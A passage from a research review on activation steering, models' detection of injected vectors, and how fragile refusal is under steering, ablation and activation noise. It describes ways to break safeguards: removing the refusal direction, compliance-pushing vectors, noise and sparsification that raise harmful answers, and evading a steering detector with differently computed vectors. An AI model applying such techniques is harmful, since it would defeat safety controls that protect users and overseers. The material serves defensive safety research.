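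Whether this counts as introspection matters less for compensation, since even a general signal that something is unusual would be a response to the perturbation. But a signal that can't distinguish a steering vector from an odd prompt, and carries little information about the vector's content, would be a poor guide to what a later layer should cancel.

### When detection appears in training

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied detection mainly in Gemma3-27B, injecting 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. They counted any coherent report of an injection as a detection, even if the model named the wrong concept, so their rates aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%. The instruction-tuned model detected 38% of injections on average and gave no false positives. Detection rates varied widely by concept, with 55 concepts detected at least 90% of the time and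 63 never detected.

The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers didn't indicate whether a vector had been injected. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of training to see when this changes. The base model and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model both gave many false positives and couldn't distinguish injection trials from control trials. After direct preference optimization (DPO), false positives fell almost to zero, while the model still detected a moderate share of injections.

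They then trained the SFT model on 5,000 preference pairs in several different ways, to see which part of DPO was responsible. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The score is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points:

| Further training of the SFT model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
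| SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | −15.6 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss, with a drift penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preference labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preference labels reversed | −21.8 |

All three successful methods train the model to favour one answer over another. SFT on the preferred answers alone doesn't help. Staying close to the starting model doesn't explain the benefit, since SFT still fails with the drift penalty and DPO works without its reference model. The labels have to be consistent, because shuffling them removes nearly all of the benefit. DPO applied directly to the base model gave +8.4, so SFT isn't a necessary first step.

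The negative scores mean that the model reported an injection less often when there was one than when there wasn't. This may be partly because an injection can make an answer incoherent, and the judge counted incoherent answers as non-detections.

These results link detection to preference optimization, but not to safety training in particular. The preference pairs covered eight domains, including mathematics, code and safety. Training without the safety pairs still gave a score of +11.5. Training on safety pairs alone gave +3.8, the lowest score of any single domain, while training on multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9.

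DPO also doesn't fully explain Gemma's results. When Macar and colleagues applied it to Gemma's base model, the best score was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's instruction-tuned version, and one choice of settings gave −4.9. They suspect that Google's post-training includes other stages or data that matter. They also don't know why a contrastive loss produces detection, since none of these runs trained the model to report injections.

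### How the vector changes the answer

To trace the signal through Gemma3-27B, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but approximate what the model's MLPs compute.

Macar and colleagues use the term "gates" for certain features in layers 45 to 61 that promote the answer "No" when there is no injection. The most important gate, in layer 45, is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, both for a given vector and for its opposite. A single transcoder feature can't compute this response by itself, so earlier features must compute part of it.

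The injected vector first activates some of these earlier features, the evidence carriers, which are most common in the layer right after the injection. Each carrier becomes more active as the stream moves further in that carrier's preferred direction. Some carriers respond to related concepts, such as the features for geological terms that the "granite" vector activates, while others respond to many concepts. The carriers make the gates less active, which weakens the default "No" and allows the model to answer "Yes".

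Macar and colleagues tested these steps by setting features back to their normal activity during an injection. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the layer-45 gate, as expected if the carriers had been suppressing it. Resetting the gates reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' activity from injection runs into runs without an injection, and the model then falsely reported one in up to 25.1% of cases. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing only the top-ranked ones had little effect on detection.

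The gate responds much more weakly to injections in the base model, so post-training seems to have developed this circuit rather than just teaching the model to use one it already had.

The circuit is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that the model detects whichever vectors point in a "yes" direction. If that were so, injecting the opposite of such a vector should make "yes" less likely. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other and injected the difference in both directions. For 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

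Transcoders only approximate the model, so their features may not match its actual computation. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided them in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* by working directly with attention heads. They injected a vector at one of ten token positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". In three models, changing the outputs of 32 middle-layer heads affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two later heads helped determine which position it named. Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered in Gemma3-27B. The two results are compatible, because a group of heads can be important even if each one is dispensable, and naming a position is a different task from saying yes or no.

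### Ability that models don't show by default

Macar and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B. At an injection strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They tried the same on four other models and found smaller improvements, the largest being about 15 percentage points in OLMo-3.1-32B. Removing a random direction generally gave no improvement.

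Their explanation is that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this suppresses true reports of injections. Their fine-tuning results support this explanation. When they fine-tuned models on preference pairs that favoured affirming internal states, most models detected more injections, with few false positives. Pairs that only favoured emotional language increased false positives as well as detections.

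A lower threshold for saying yes could be enough to explain these numbers. Suppose the model says yes whenever an internal signal exceeds a threshold, and the signal is normally distributed with the same spread in trials with and without an injection. A detection rate of 63.8% and a false positive rate of 7.3% then put the two averages 1.8 standard deviations apart. With the same averages, raising the threshold until the model detects only 10.8% of injections lowers the false positive rate to about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The refusal direction may therefore affect only how readily the model reports the vector, not how well it detects it.

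Other experiments also find a signal that doesn't appear in the model's answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into the first exchange of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Token probabilities read from the intermediate layers showed that, after an injection, "yes" became very likely around layer 60 of 64 and then much less likely in the last few layers. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, so prompting isn't a dependable way to bring out the signal.

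Macar and colleagues got their best results by training a single vector that they added permanently to one MLP's output. It raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false positives. The vector left the rest of the model unchanged, so most of the detection machinery must already have been there.

Models don't report every perturbation, though. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected pain states changed the models' behaviour and remained decodable from their activations. The models could be trained to name these states without error, but without that training they reported them no more often than in matched controls, apart from a 2.2-point excess in one test.

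### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) tried to make detection reliable by fine-tuning seven instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using LoRA. They injected vectors for 500 concepts about two-thirds of the way through each model, at the last token of the prompt, and trained the model to report the injection and name the concept. The training data also included clean prompts and random vectors, for which the correct answer was that there was no injection. Half of the data was ordinary instructions, to preserve the models' general abilities.

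The models were tested on 121 new concepts. The best one, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the models gave false positives on clean prompts. Detection depended sharply on injection strength. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 94% at a strength of 2.

The trained models did not become general detectors of perturbations. Rivera and Africa computed vectors for the same concepts by other methods, gave them all the same length and tested them on Gemma 2 9B. Detection depended on how closely a vector matched the difference-of-means vectors from training:

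| Method of finding the vector | Cosine with the training method's vector | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (used in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The detection is this narrow partly because the training explicitly taught the models to ignore random vectors. Someone who wants to steer a model unnoticed can therefore easily evade the detector by using a method that produces different vectors.

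Rivera and Africa then examined how vectors for unrelated concepts all lead to the same report. At each layer after the injection they measured the perturbation:

Δ = h(steered) − h(clean)

They averaged Δ at the last layer over the training concepts and called the result the detection direction. For 18 new concepts, the cosine between Δ and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. The model therefore rotates different vectors towards one shared direction. A single matrix A and a constant vector b predicted most of this change:

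Δ(last layer) ≈ Av + b

For new concepts, the predicted perturbation had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, compared with 0.44 for a prediction that could only rescale the original vector v. Adding the predicted perturbation directly to the last layer, skipping the layers in between, gave the model a 0.503 probability of reporting an injection, almost the same as the 0.502 in a normal steered run. Adding v there instead gave 0.326.

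Some of this convergence is expected, because the last layer determines the next token and all of these runs are about to give the same kind of answer. For "anger", the predicted perturbation strongly raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". The steady rotation through earlier layers is more informative. With the LoRA matrices switched off, the model transforms injected vectors in a similarly regular way, but towards a different direction that doesn't trigger a report. Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing computation.

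### Detection without resistance

A model that can tell it is being steered might be expected to resist better. Rivera and Africa tested this with 150 factual questions from a set called PopQA. For each question they made a vector that pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer, and they counted how often the model gave that answer. The figures are averages over six steering strengths:

| Model | Detection after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before training | Steered to the wrong answer, after training |
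|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The size of the increase didn't correspond to how well each model detected injections. Qwen 2.5 7B learned to detect most injections and had the smallest increase, while DeepSeek 7B detected only half and had an increase nearly three times as large.

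The trained models probably lost less resistance than the numbers suggest. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't be the targeted wrong one. The trained models stayed fluent, so they had more opportunities to give that answer. The averages also include no unsteered runs, so they don't show how often the trained models would have given the same wrong answers without steering.

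The second test used 100 harmful requests and a vector that pushes towards compliance. Without steering, the original Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of the requests and the trained version with 23%. At the highest strength, the figures were 19% and 55%. Steering added 18 percentage points in the original model and 32 in the trained one, but it multiplied the odds of compliance by about 23 in the original and about 4 in the trained one. Detection training clearly made the model less safe, but whether it also made the model more sensitive to this vector depends on which of these two measures one uses.

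Rivera and Africa offer two explanations. Detection and generation may use separate pathways, so the model reports the perturbation but doesn't counteract the vector's effect on its other outputs. Or fine-tuning may have damaged the model's factual recall and its refusals.

The first explanation could explain why detection fails to help, but not why the models became easier to steer. Damage to the models can explain the increase, and there is good evidence of damage. The jump from 1% to 23% compliance happened without any steering. Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest increase on PopQA, also lost the most general ability, with its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, falling from 82.8% to 13.0%. The damage also makes the first explanation harder to assess, because it could hide a small benefit from detection.

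A cleaner test would compare each trained model with one that had received the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions only. Another would use models that lost less general ability when they learned detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) trained Llama-1B to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. The model's average accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 49.1% to 46.7%. If such a model were no harder to steer than before, damage would be a much less likely explanation. Rivera and Africa could also reduce the damage in their Gemma model by scaling down the LoRA matrices. At 70% of full strength, the model still detected 77% of injections and scored 66.5% on GSM8K.

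Even without these tests, detection alone gives little reason to expect resistance. The training rewarded correct reports but never rewarded correct answers under steering. The circuit in Gemma3-27B also doesn't oppose the vector in any known way. When the carriers suppress the gates, the model becomes more likely to say "Yes", but this doesn't subtract anything from the stream along the injected direction. By contrast, base models offset part of an ablation's damage through self-repair, without any sign that they can report it. Detecting a perturbation and opposing it are therefore different abilities, and these experiments show only that post-training produces detection.

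## Ordinary safety training under steering and noise

Developers usually train a model to refuse without perturbing its activations, so the training doesn't reward the model for refusing under perturbation. Pretraining gives models some ability to offset ablations and absorb small perturbations, but most of the evidence suggests that post-training doesn't extend this ability to refusal. However, few experiments compare a model before and after safety training.

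### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that refusal is fragile. For each chat model they tested, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for refusal and removed its direction from the residual stream at every layer and token position. Before the removal, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions; afterward, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests too. Arditi and colleagues concluded that this one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

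Their experiment removed the direction at every layer, so it can't show whether later layers would have compensated. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies a different behaviour in an 80-layer model, gives the reason for removing a direction at all layers, which is that later layers could write it back if it were removed at only one. Even removal at all 80 layers didn't eliminate the behaviour, which fell from 21 to 9 cases out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Testing whether later layers restore refusal would require removing the direction at a single layer and measuring how much of it returns in later ones.

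Later work has revised the idea of a single direction. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that removing a direction may leave the activation at a value the model never normally produces. Suppose activations average 3 along the refusal direction for harmless requests and 8 for harmful ones. Removal sets both to 0, which is normal for neither. Removing the direction from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 made it produce nonsense. Such a model no longer gives harmful answers, but only because the edit has broken it, so we shouldn't count this as resistance.

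Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 categories of refusal. Some concerned safety, and others concerned requests that were too vague to answer or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, and the safety-related directions resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. After an ablation, other components of refusal remained, so refusals that survive an ablation aren't necessarily a sign of compensation, as Barez and colleagues warn.

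### Three ways of teaching refusal

If ordinary training can make refusal robust, the choice of training method might matter. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse in three ways:

- Plain SFT.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), in which the model also learns to write out why a request is safe or harmful before it answers.
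- ORPO, a form of preference optimization that, unlike DPO, needs no frozen reference model.

Nguyen and colleagues matched the training settings across methods. Both kinds of SFT used the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they matched the safety prompts with a larger set and obtained 11,179 training examples, all of them safety data according to the paper. ORPO therefore differs from the other methods in its data as well as its objective, and it may have benefited from seeing more safety examples.

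Before perturbing anything, they measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to 2,000 prompts that disguise harmful requests:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 59.1% | 51.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% |
| Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% |

ORPO did best in every model, but the ORPO models also refused about a third of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The SFT models refused more of these, between 36% and 62%.

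Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components that produce refusal, using a technique called activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activation with its activation on a harmless prompt, and let the rest of the model run. With D for the logit of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token, the component's causal effect is

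effect = (D(patched) − D(harmful)) / (D(harmless) − D(harmful))

If D is 6 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless one and 2 after patching, the effect is (2 − 6) / (−4 − 6) = 0.4, so the patch moved the model 40% of the way to its behaviour on the harmless prompt. A negative effect means that the component made refusal less likely. The researchers averaged over 256 pairs of prompts and focused on the five layers with the largest effects, which were late in the network for all three methods.

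After SFT, one attention head in Llama (head 25 in layer 30) had the dominant effect, which was to suppress refusal (−0.33). Its effect weakened to −0.20 under Ra-SFT and −0.15 under ORPO, as MLPs became more important. Under Ra-SFT, a single MLP in layer 31 had an effect of +0.90, whereas ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs.

In Gemma, all the components examined had similar effects under both SFT and ORPO, between +0.24 and +0.47. Under Ra-SFT, one MLP promoted refusal (+0.25), another suppressed it (−0.44), and the attention heads had little effect. In Qwen, by contrast, MLPs had the largest effects under every method.

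The training method therefore changes which components produce refusal, but the same method can concentrate the effect in fewer components in one model and spread it across more in another. The method also changes the refusal direction. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after Ra-SFT, and all of these directions had moved away from the base model's.

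Nguyen and colleagues describe Gemma's even pattern as redundant. Many components contribute to refusal in Gemma, but we have no sign that any of them takes over when another fails, as backup heads do. Patching a single component moved the model a quarter to a half of the way towards its harmless behaviour. The later components were free to react to each patch, so if they had taken over, the effect would have been small.

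### Steering at different layers

Nguyen and colleagues next steered the trained models along their refusal directions on 250 of the disguised harmful prompts. They compared two sets of five layers. In what they call recognition layers, the refusal direction is largest relative to the rest of the stream. In execution layers, patching has the largest effect. The recognition layers usually come earlier. The table gives the rate of harmful answers without steering and with the strongest steering towards refusal:

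| Model and training | Recognition layers | Execution layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 43.2% → 39.6% |
| Gemma, Ra-SFT | 36.0% → 17.2% | 38.0% → 32.8% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 31.2% → 20.4% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 18.8% → 8.4% |

Steering the recognition layers worked better than steering the execution layers in the first three rows. In the ORPO version of Qwen, the fall was slightly larger at the execution layers (10.4 points against 8.8), although the paper calls the advantage of the recognition layers consistent. The smaller differences are uncertain because each figure comes from a single run. With 250 prompts, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

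Steering mostly has more effect in earlier layers than in later ones. We would expect the opposite if later layers generally cancelled a steering vector, since early steering leaves more layers to do the cancelling. But this isn't a clean test, because the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so the same steering strength is probably a larger push relative to it in earlier layers.

The strongest steering also damaged some models. In the SFT version of Qwen, steering the recognition layers at full strength reduced accuracy on a subset of MMLU from 59% to 30%. This damage can't explain the whole effect on refusal, because steering at half that strength cut harmful answers from 32.8% to 15.6% without changing accuracy. Gemma's accuracy stayed stable throughout. Llama's collapsed at low strengths after all three kinds of training, reaching zero after SFT and ORPO and 4% after Ra-SFT,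 so we could learn little from its refusals under steering.

Most of these runs pushed models towards refusal, which tests whether steering can make them safer. The runs that pushed models away from refusal are more relevant to how robust refusal is. In the ORPO version of Gemma, the strongest push away from refusal reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 31.6% to 20.4%, while harmful answers rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In the SFT version of Qwen, a similar push reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised harmful answers from 31.2% to 39.6%.

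Gemma's refusals of harmful requests thus held up well against this push, but that could happen without compensation. If harmful prompts lie further from the boundary between refusing and answering than harmless ones do, the same push will carry more of the harmless prompts across it. We also can't conclude from comparing the two models that ORPO makes refusal more robust than SFT does, because the models have different architectures and the researchers steered them at different places. Nguyen and colleagues didn't report steering the base models either, so we can't tell how much any of the training changed the response to steering.

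### Steering a single attention head

One of their results may seem to show self-repair in refusal. They steered the output of a single attention head in layer 40 of Gemma, chosen for its comparatively large effect on refusal. In the SFT version, steering towards refusal did almost nothing. The rate of harmful answers was 36.0% without steering, and 37.2% and 35.2% at two higher strengths. In the ORPO version, steering away from refusal slightly *increased* refusals of harmless prompts, from 30.8% to 33.2%.

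Nguyen and colleagues say that the failure of steering in the SFT version is consistent with the Hydra effect, the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found after ablating layers. They suggest that other components respond when one head changes, but they infer this from the failed steering and from the heads' similar causal effects. They didn't measure whether any other component's output changed, or freeze the other components to see whether steering would then work. The paper is also inconsistent about which version shows the effect, since its discussion attributes it to the ORPO version.

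Self-repair is a doubtful explanation because the head is near the end of the model. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, numbered from 0, so only the MLP in layer 40 and all of layer 41 come after this head. These could compensate, as the last layers sometimes do after an ablation, but they would have to offset nearly all of the push.

There are simpler explanations. If many heads contribute about equally to refusal, changing one may be too little to alter the model's answers, even if the others behave as before. Gemma 2 also normalises the combined output of its attention heads before adding it to the stream, which limits how much steering one head can change the stream. The test was also rather insensitive. With the steering code installed but the strength set to zero, the SFT version had a rate of 36.0%, compared with 43.2% in the layer experiments. This 7.2-point difference is larger than any change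 the steering produced.

The same method failed in Llama for a more obvious reason, which is that the SFT version just repeated the question at zero strength and a single token at the highest strength. The single-head experiments show that this method controls refusal poorly, but they don't show that safety training has taught the model to restore refusal.

### Random noise in the activations

Steering tests how refusal responds to pushing a model's activations in a particular direction. Random noise is a weaker test in one respect, because models generally respond less to random directions than to meaningful ones. But it matters more in practice, because some methods for running models more efficiently introduce errors into their activations. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied these errors in ten safety-trained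 chat models.

They first applied several of the compute-saving methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how often the model gave harmful answers to 520 malicious instructions. They also measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

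One of these methods, called sparsification, sets the smallest activations to zero:

| Share of activations set to zero | Harmful answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 8.05 |
| 10% | 5.00% | 8.05 |
| 25% | 28.85% | 8.09 |
| 50% | 57.12% | 8.57 |
| 90% | 0.02% | 206.47 |

With a quarter of the activations removed, the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before but answered more than a quarter of the malicious instructions. With 90% removed, it was too damaged to answer anything, so the rate of harmful answers fell again.

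To cover a wider range of errors, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of the MLPs, following the bell-shaped distribution they had found in real errors. For each model they increased the noise until the rate of harmful answers peaked. Five of the ten models show the range of results:

| Model | Standard deviation of noise | Harmful answers, before → at peak | Perplexity, before → at peak |
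|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.045 | 1.3% → 56.7% | 7.84 → 7.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.075 | 0.2% → 69.2% | 8.05 → 14.79 |
| Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | 0.040 | 0.0% → 82.6% | 6.71 → 24.79 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.200 | 34.6% → 73.2% | 6.13 → 6.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.200 | 0.0% → 37.5% | 5.74 → 5.81 |

Because the researchers chose the worst noise level for each model, these are estimates of how bad the effect can get, not of the effect of typical noise. Zhang and colleagues say the noise barely affected the usefulness of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the model's perplexity nearly doubled. Their claim fits Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct much better.

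A model that had learned to protect its refusals in particular should keep refusing at noise levels that begin to harm its other abilities. In several of these models, refusal failed first. However, perplexity is less sensitive to small changes because it averages over many tokens, whereas a refusal can depend on one close decision at the start of an answer, which a small change may reverse. A fairer comparison would use other single, close decisions, such as whether a statement is true.

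Refusing reliably without noise didn't guarantee robustness either. Phi-3-Mini answered none of the malicious instructions without noise, but over four-fifths of them at the noise level where it answered the most. Shahani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. In their experiments, random noise raised harmful output by up to 27%, and deeper safety training gave no extra protection.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the layer at which the noise began. Noise did the most damage in the first few layers, usually the first four or five. When it began later, it had little effect, even though most of the network was still noisy. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, activations for harmful prompts normally form a cluster separate from those for harmless ones. With noise, the average cosine similarity among the harmful prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and the two groups overlapped. Noise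 may therefore make the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. If so, the later layers may be working normally on the wrong information, and a mechanism that protected only the components producing refusals would not help.

### Base models and chat models under the same perturbation

None of the noise results so far include base models, so they can't show whether safety training gives *some* protection. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. It used 100 harmful prompts and perturbed one layer at a time for every generated token. The main test used random noise, and a stronger one used the model's gradients to choose a direction that favours harmful answers.

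They scaled each perturbation so that its entries had the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's entries. This makes the two vectors equally long, so it is misleading to call the perturbations small, as they do. If the mean is close to zero, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the activation, so adding it rotates the activation by about 45° and makes it about 1.4 times as long. Refusal could fail under a perturbation this large even if the model still refused reliably under small ones.

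Gu and colleagues report two success rates. The any-layer rate counts a prompt if perturbing at least one layer led to a harmful answer, and the peak-layer rate is the success rate at the single most vulnerable layer:

| Model | Random, any layer | Random, peak layer | Gradient-based, any layer | Gradient-based, peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 96% | 55% | 100% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 89% | 45% | 100% | 74% |
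| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 99% | 69% | 99% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 96% | 41% | 99% | 82% |

The any-layer rates are high partly because they give an attack many chances to succeed. If perturbing a single layer succeeded on 10% of prompts, independently for each of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers, the any-layer rate would be 1 − 0.9²⁸, or about 95%. In practice, attacks on different layers tend to succeed on the same prompts, so this calculation overstates the effect. But the any-layer rate also accumulates mistakes by the judge, a language model that agreed with human labels on only 79% of answers in a test.

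The peak-layer rates are more informative, but under random noise they don't consistently show that safety training helps. In one test, the instruction-tuned Llama gave harmful answers to 41% of prompts at its weakest layer, compared with 69% for the base model. In a separate test with three random seeds, the peak-layer rates were 66%, 60% and 55% for the base model and 42%, 56% and 65% for the instruction-tuned one. The averages, 60% and 54%, are too close to tell apart given the variation between seeds.

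With the gradient-based perturbation, the instruction-tuned models had no advantage. The two versions of Qwen had almost identical peak-layer rates, and the instruction-tuned Llama did worse than its base version. Without any perturbation, the instruction-tuned models had given very few harmful answers, so the training had changed their normal behaviour a great deal. But a strong enough perturbation at one layer removed most or all of the difference from the base models.

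This comparison is the closest so far to the test the question requires, and it gives no good evidence that safety training teaches models to compensate. It doesn't rule out weak compensation, because Gu and colleagues didn't increase the perturbation gradually from zero. A chat model might withstand small perturbations that change a base model's answers and still fail under the large one they used.

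Gu and colleagues think that safety training mainly changes what models output and does not change their internal representations enough. Nguyen and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because all three of their training methods moved the refusal direction and changed which components mattered. Post-training can evidently reorganise how a model refuses without making the refusal robust.

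Among the successful attacks that Gu and colleagues collected, the most vulnerable layer was earlier in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model for all three pairs. It was layer 27 in the base Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 14 in the instruction-tuned version, compared with layers 23 and 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 17 and 9 in Llama-3.2-3B. But the later published version, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (2026), calls the most vulnerable layer an unstable property, and it can change even after training meant to make the model more robust. A defence that protected only the currently weakest layer might therefore leave another one exposed. The same paper finds that the vulnerable prompts are more consistent, with some remaining vulnerable across the whole network.

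These middle and late layers don't match the early ones that Zhang and colleagues identified. Differences in method could explain this. Zhang and colleagues added noise of a fixed size to the MLPs of many layers at once, while Gu and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time and scaled the noise to that layer's activations. Neither experiment alone shows where refusal is most fragile in general.

Gu and colleagues also found that longer answers were more often harmful, and that the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed models' predictions grew with each token. We would expect the opposite if the models usually recovered during generation. But the growing difference is only weak evidence that the models fail to compensate internally. Once the perturbed model has written a different word, it continues from a different text, so its predictions would move further from the original ones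 even if the noise stopped.

A series of checkpoints from one model family could separate the stages of post-training better than these pairs can. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) reports that steerability correlates with the stage of post-training across seven Olmo 3 models. But it steers honesty, not refusal, and it trains a steering adapter for each model instead of adding a fixed vector. A difference between stages could therefore mean only that the adapter was easier or harder to train, not that the model responds differently to a given perturbation. The steering scores also typically have a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points over three random seeds, which is a lot of noise for a trend across seven models.

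## Training designed to resist attacks on internal representations

Several groups have tried to train models to keep refusing while their activations are perturbed. They usually assume an attacker who has the model's weights and can therefore steer the model or permanently remove its refusal direction.

People with only text access can't do this directly, but a prompt can sometimes push the activations the same way. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) studied successful attacks on three chat models, made by rewriting harmful requests in four ways. In nearly all layers, the rewriting moved the activations against the refusal direction, far more consistently than expected by chance. When they reset the activations along this direction to their average for the original requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. The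 rewritten prompts evidently weaken the refusal signal. But adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so the reset could also block an attack that works in some other way.

If a defended model keeps refusing under attack, its later layers may have learned to repair the damage. Alternatively, training may have spread refusal over more directions or components, so that removing one matters less. Or refusal may work much as before but be harder for an attacker to find. Only repair would be active compensation. Most of the evidence consists of harmful-answer rates, which can't distinguish these explanations on their own.

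### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training fine-tunes a model to behave well while an algorithm perturbs its activations to make it fail. Split the model into a part f, which turns the text x into activations at some layer, and a part g, which turns those activations into an output. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the method as a single minimax problem:

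min over θ, max over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with |δ| < ε

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the perturbation and ε is its maximum length. The loss L(…, y) is low when the model is likely to produce the refusal y, and L(…, ỹ) is low when it is likely to produce the harmful answer ỹ. The whole expression is therefore large when the harmful answer is more likely than the refusal.

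Training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for a harmful δ by following the gradient a short way, shrinking δ back to the limit if it is too long, and repeating, 16 times in this version. The outer step holds δ fixed and updates the weights to make refusal more likely when δ is present. Suppose the refusal has a loss of 1 and the harmful answer a loss of 9, so the expression equals −8. The inner step might find a δ that changes the losses to 6 and 2, which raises the expression to +4. The outer step then updates the weights to lower it, and the next inner step searches for a new δ that raises it again under the updated weights.

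In earlier, untargeted versions, the inner step only made the good answer less likely. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the targeted version, where the inner step makes a specific bad answer more likely. They perturbed the residual stream at four layers, only at the prompt tokens. To preserve the model's general abilities, they mixed in ordinary conversations or penalised drift from the original model.

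They tested the result with text attacks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates of successful attack were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| An algorithm searches for text to append | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

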